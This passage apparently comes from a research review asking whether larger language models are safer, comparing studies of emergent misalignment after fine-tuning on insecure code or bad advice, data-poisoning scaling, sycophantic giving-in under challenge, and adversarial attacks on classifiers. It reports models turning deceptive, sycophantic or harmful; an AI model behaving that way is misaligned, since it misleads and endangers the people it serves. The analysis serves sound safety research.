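| Qwen3.5 2B | 3.5 | 0.34 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 3.5 | 0.32 | 6.42 |
| Qwen3 4B | 3 | 0.57 | 13.09 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.5 | 1.06 | 13.72 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.5 | 0.23 | 19.34 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the separation grows with size, while the ratio depends mainly on the post-training of each generation. The two Qwen3.5 models fit the second claim, with nearly equal ratios. The two Qwen2.5 models contradict it because they have the highest and lowest ratios in the table, 1.06 and 0.23, despite belonging to the same generation.

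Differences between generations account for about 23% of the variance in the ratio. With five models in three generations, assigning the values at random would give an average share of 50%. The table therefore provides no support for an effect of generation, though five models are too few to rule one out.

The claim about size is more plausible, since the larger model has greater separation in both generations with two sizes. But generation may matter too, since at 4 billion parameters the separation is about twice as large in Qwen3 as in Qwen3.5. Even a clear difference between generations would not show that post-training was the cause, because other parts of the training recipe also change.

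The internal measure also did not match behaviour in one test, in which Liu and colleagues asked factual questions and then challenged the model's correct answers. Qwen3 4B had a far greater separation than Qwen3.5 2B, which would suggest that it gives in less often, but it gave in on 60% of 30 questions and the 2B model on 36.7%. With so few questions, the difference is just under two standard errors.

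### What a list of settings leaves open

A complete list of training settings would still not show how much each one affected safety. In Llama 2, the 70B model was both the largest and the only one trained on answers selected from its own outputs. Any difference between it and the smaller models could come from its size, the source of its training answers, or both. To separate these effects, Meta would have to train a smaller model on answers selected from its own outputs, or train the 70B model on another model's.

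Developers also make choices during training that do not appear in a table of settings. Meta ran PPO for between 200 and 400 steps and used held-out tests to decide when to stop. Two model sizes with the same stopping rule could therefore receive different amounts of training.

In each round, Meta also chose the best of several candidate models, using reward model scores and then, for major versions, human ratings. This selection can create a gap between sizes trained with the same recipe. If candidates' scores vary only by chance and are normally distributed, the best of five will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. In the 150-model study, the standard deviation between post-training seeds was 2.1 points. With that spread, a developer who tried five candidates at one size and one at another, and chose purely on safety, would make the first size look about 2.4 points safer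 on average. Touvron and colleagues do not report how many candidates Meta tried at each size.

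## Experiments that train several sizes alike

Researchers can remove some of the differences between released sizes by giving every model the same additional training. The 150-model project did this for refusal, at three sizes of up to 1 billion parameters. Most experiments on larger models study emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Their results conflict on whether larger models are more susceptible to it.

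### Inducing and scoring emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then gave some harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would wish for. Later researchers produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and wrong answers to trivia questions. Most of them used LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

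To score the result, a researcher asks the model unrelated questions, and a judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The choice of questions greatly affects the measured rate of misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley and colleagues picked their eight main questions after seeing results. The misalignment rate was 20% on those questions but 6% on 48 others fixed in advance.

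Any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, so Schreiber and Goldstein also trained a second copy of each model on secure code:

effect = alignment score after secure code − alignment score after insecure code

### Results by size

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025) reports emergent misalignment in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. In an earlier study cited by Schreiber and Goldstein, Dickson tested models from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models tended to be less misaligned (correlation −0.63), but the result was not significant (p = 0.07), and these figures imply a sample of only about nine models.

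Schreiber and Goldstein tested GPT-4o and 12 open models. Each model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and a judge scored the completions from 0 to 10. The table shows the effect for the open models. Models marked "base" had no post-training.

| Model | Effect, first seed | Effect, second seed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | −0.28 | +0.28 |
| Qwen3 30B | +0.29 | +0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B base | +0.34 | +1.00 |
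| Qwen3 235B | +1.02 | +1.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.22 | +0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | +0.07 | No result |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.33 | −0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 70B base | +0.99 | +2.06 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | +0.11 | +0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 671B | +3.06 | +4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 671B base | +1.34 | +2.29 |

GPT-4o had an effect of +2.38. Across all 13 models, the effect correlated with size (r = 0.67, p = 0.012). Among the open models, only Qwen3 235B and the post-trained DeepSeek-V3.1 had a significant effect with both seeds, so Schreiber and Goldstein suggest a threshold at around 200 billion parameters. The effect was reversed in GPT-OSS 20B, which scored better after insecure code than after secure code, but the difference was not significant with either seed.

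*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code also lowered alignment in GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion parameters. This is consistent with a size threshold, but the experiment didn't test the threshold because it included no small models.

Two other comparisons found no clear effect of size. In June 2026, researchers compared optimisers (the rules that turn training errors into changes in the weights) across 12 models. They found no systematic effect of size above 1 billion parameters, but a sevenfold spread between optimisers.

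Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 harmful datasets, with the same settings throughout. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous advice, and expressed each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

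A behaviour that rises from 20% to 40% of answers has a shift of 0.25.

| Model | Average shift | Change in share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | −16.7 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | −26.5 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | −14.2 points |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | −23.0 points |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | −0.1 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | −0.9 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | −12.9 points |
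| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | −11.1 points |

The rank correlation between size and shift in this table is about −0.1. The 4- and 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models shifted by almost the same amount, although their unsafe rates differed by 6.9 points in the survey by Deniz and colleagues. The similar shifts don't explain that gap, because each is measured from the model's own rate before fine-tuning. The two models also shifted differently on individual behaviours. Sycophancy barely changed in the 4-billion model (0.005) but rose in the 12-billion one (0.116), while false statements increased more in the smaller model.

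An experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family produced an irregular curve like those seen in surveys. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned the full, mini and nano versions on wrong trivia answers and, separately, on insecure code, then scored harmfulness from 0 to 1.

| Training data | Nano | Mini | Full |
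|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Insecure code | 0.21 | 0.56 | About 0.40 (implied by the average) |

The middle size, mini, was the least harmful after training on the trivia data and the most harmful after training on the code. With 320 test prompts, the gap between nano and mini on trivia is nearly five standard errors, so the choice of prompts can't explain it. Differences in training might, because Vaugrante and colleagues set the learning-rate multiplier at 0.1 for nano, the smallest model, and 2 for the other two. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights, so nano was trained much more gently.

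### Few models and different starting points

Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation comes mainly from the four models with about 200 billion parameters or more. For the nine smaller models, the averages in their table give a correlation of only about 0.3, and a correlation across nine models must reach 0.67 to be significant. For all 13 models, the same averages give between 0.75 and 0.8, slightly above the published figure. Two of the four large models are versions of DeepSeek-V3.1, and the size of GPT-4o is an outside estimate. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that two models or differences between families could be driving the result.

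Schreiber and Goldstein's measure of size is also debatable. They count all the weights in Qwen3 235B, but it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 22 billion of them for each token. If the active weights matter more, this model belongs among the mid-sized ones, and the threshold disappears or moves.

Post-training made as much difference as size. At 70 billion parameters, the average effect was +1.53 in the Llama 3.1 base model and −0.02 in the post-trained Llama 3.3. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the post-trained model had the larger effect, at +3.74 compared with +1.82 for the base model. The effect rose by only 1.1 points between Qwen3's 4- and 235-billion-parameter models. Susceptibility appears to grow with size in Llama's base models but not in its post-trained ones.

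Adding the same training to every size leaves earlier differences in place, including any distillation or extra safety data that a developer gave only some models. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, models that were more aligned at the start lost more alignment after training on insecure code (correlation −0.60). Initial alignment did not predict the difference between copies trained on secure code and copies trained on insecure code (−0.15), so well-aligned models may lose more under any fine-tuning. Without a harmless control, researchers could mistake that loss for an effect of size if a developer had put more safety work into its larger models.

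### Different data

Differences in training data explain much of the conflict between findings of misalignment at 0.5 billion parameters and a proposed threshold near 200 billion. Turner and colleagues built datasets of bad medical, financial and sports advice, while the threshold comes from models trained on insecure code. When Schreiber and Goldstein switched to reckless medical advice, all 12 models they trained became significantly misaligned, including the small ones. Larger models were still affected more, and the correlation between size and misalignment rose to 0.90.

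The same contrast appears within single models. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports a misalignment rate of 4.0% in a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on insecure code and 29.2% in one trained on subtly wrong professional advice. Schreiber and Goldstein cite experiments by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3 32B had a misalignment rate of 0% after training on insecure code and about 42% after training on bad medical advice. Qwen3 8B had a rate between 0% and 9% after training on the medical data.

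Both models in that last comparison belong to one family, so it looks like strong evidence that size matters. But Domingues and colleagues, averaging over 13 datasets and eight behaviours, found a slightly larger shift in the 8-billion-parameter model than in the 32-billion one (0.236 against 0.197). Both results could be right, because the result on a single dataset may differ from the average.

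The format of the training data also affects misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content, and misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. They also used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how close test prompts were to the training data. Closer prompts drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning (average rank correlation with distance −0.73). Models of different sizes in one family have separate internal representations, so the same question could be close to the training data for one size and further away for another, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

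### Identical settings and unequal treatment

Larger models often learn more from each example, so the same dataset can change their behaviour more. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on data that included harmful examples. The larger models learned the harmful behaviour faster. If researchers train every size for the same number of steps, they may therefore be comparing a large model that has learned the data well with a small one that has learned much less of it.

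Misalignment depends strongly on how far training has gone. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and Microsoft's Phi-4 on narrow harmful data. In most cases, misalignment rose roughly with the logarithm of the fall in training loss. They also tried several learning-rate schedules on one of the Qwen models, and none gave much better alignment at an equal or lower loss.

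Suppose two sizes follow exactly the same relation:

misalignment = 10 points × ln(starting loss / final loss)

If a small and a large model both start at a loss of 2.0, and the small one ends at 1.0 while the large one ends at 0.8, their misalignment is 6.9 and 9.2 points respectively. The large model looks more susceptible, although the two would score the same at any given loss.

Schreiber and Goldstein's saved checkpoints show how much the stopping point can matter. Seven of their runs on insecure code ended with significant misalignment. For each, they identified the last checkpoint at which the secure and insecure copies did not differ significantly. By then, the model had already learned 93% of the coding task on average. The table shows how many runs had passed that checkpoint at different stages of training.

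| Training step | Runs past their last safe checkpoint | Smallest model among them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 671B |
| 20 | 3 | 235B |
| 30 | 5 | 70B |
| 40 | 7 | 30B |

The apparent size threshold falls from 671 to 30 billion parameters as training continues. Some runs involved only one of a model's two seeds. Size also does not fully determine the order, since the 671-billion base model was the last to become misaligned. Still, stopping at step 10 instead of step 40 would give a very different threshold from the same runs. The smallest models might have become misaligned with more training.

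The learning rate can matter as much. When Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, the effect shrank from 2.38 to 0.56 points, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task. That 1.8-point drop is larger than the difference between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models.

Domingues and colleagues used one learning rate for every model, Schreiber and Goldstein set it for each model by a rule of thumb, and Nghiem and colleagues chose it for each combination of model and dataset to keep answers coherent. A fixed rate may suit some sizes better than others, but adjusting it means deliberately training the sizes differently.

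The same LoRA settings can modify different parts of different models. Domingues and colleagues suspect that this is why Qwen3.8 27B hardly changed. Only 16 of its 64 layers use full attention, and their LoRA set-up did not alter the mechanism that combines information between tokens in the other 48. The near-zero result may therefore reflect the training method more than the model's resistance to bad data.

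Researchers who want matched treatment have to decide what to match:

| Held equal | What can still differ between sizes |
|---|---|
| Examples, steps and learning rate | How much each model learns |
| Final training loss | Number of steps, and how far each model moved from its starting loss |
| Skill at the narrow task | Amount of training after the skill levels off |
| Total computation | Number of examples, since each one costs more in a larger model |

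The right comparison depends on the question. Holding the examples equal shows what would happen if a customer fine-tuned different sizes on one dataset. Holding the loss equal comes closer to showing whether size changes how narrow training generalises. Researchers could answer both questions by reporting the whole curve of misalignment against loss for each size, with several seeds.

### Incoherent answers

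The coherence rule is meant to stop judges from counting nonsense as harmful, as happened in the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues. But it can also make the misalignment rate misleadingly low. In an experiment in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), pushing a model's internal activity too far in a harmful direction left few coherent answers, so the overall misalignment rate fell even though most of those answers were misaligned.

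Two models with 1,000 answers each illustrate the effect:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent answers | 900 | 300 |
| Misaligned and coherent answers | 180 | 150 |
| Share of all answers | 18% | 15% |
| Share of coherent answers | 20% | 50% |

Model A is worse by the first measure and much better by the second, and studies use both. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence, gives a real case with a smaller difference. A model trained on unusual aesthetic preferences gave 1,200 answers, of which 918 were coherent. Of those 918, 54 were misaligned, or 5.9% of the coherent answers and 4.5% of all answers. The training data contained nothing malicious, so differences of a few percentage points between sizes may be weak evidence of how models respond to harmful data in particular.

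Domingues and colleagues score only coherent answers. In their study, Qwen3 8B lost 26.5 points of coherence and Qwen3 32B lost 12.9, so the models' scores are based on different shares of their answers. If harmful answers were more likely than harmless ones to stay coherent, excluding incoherent answers would make the smaller model's score too high and could change which model ranks higher.

Coherent answers can also be misleading. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a post about experiments on Qwen3 4B, found that the standard scoring counted some answers as misaligned when the model had only carried over the style of its training data or lacked knowledge. For instance, a model trained on fiction answered a serious safety question with a rambling story. In a reply, a researcher from the original study agreed that such answers matter most when comparing models' susceptibility.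 Domingues and colleagues measured general ability separately for this reason. It fell by 5.9 points in Gemma 3 4B and rose by 1.3 in the 12B model, so the two models' equal scores may not reflect equal changes in disposition.

### Adversarial robustness

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation FAR.AI, avoids some of these problems because it covers many sizes and uses tasks with clear right answers. The researchers made classifiers from ten sizes of Pythia, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and from Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained every model for three passes over 20,000 examples of a task, with at least three seeds. They then measured how often an attacker could turn a correct classification into a wrong one. They excluded inputs that a model already got wrong, so that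 weak performance on the task would not be counted as vulnerability.

Without safety training, larger models were not consistently harder to attack. On film reviews, the attack success rate was almost 100% for the smallest Pythia model and below 20% for the largest. On spam detection, the rate was higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million. On a task that compares the lengths of two words, larger models were no harder to attack. Differences in pretraining data cannot explain this uneven trend, because all the Pythia sizes were trained on the same data.

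Howe and colleagues also tested whether the post-trained Qwen2.5 models kept refusing harmful requests under attack. Robustness rose steadily with size. They attribute this to the models' safety training, but Alibaba did that training, so it may have differed between sizes. The test sets also differed, because only requests that a model had refused before the attack counted. The 0.5-billion-parameter model had refused about 56% of the requests, and the 14-billion-parameter model about 98%.

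The researchers then gave the classifiers adversarial training, which adds successful attacks to the training data over repeated rounds. On several tasks, this cut attack success from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds and fewer examples to reach the same robustness, but more computation. For example, if a model with ten times as many parameters needs half as many rounds, and each round takes ten times as much computation, it uses five times as much in total.

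Large models used each example more efficiently, but those that began with an advantage kept it during adversarial training without widening it. Large models transferred more of their robustness to an attack slightly different from the one used in training, while some small models stopped improving against it. No size gained reliable protection against a less familiar attack.
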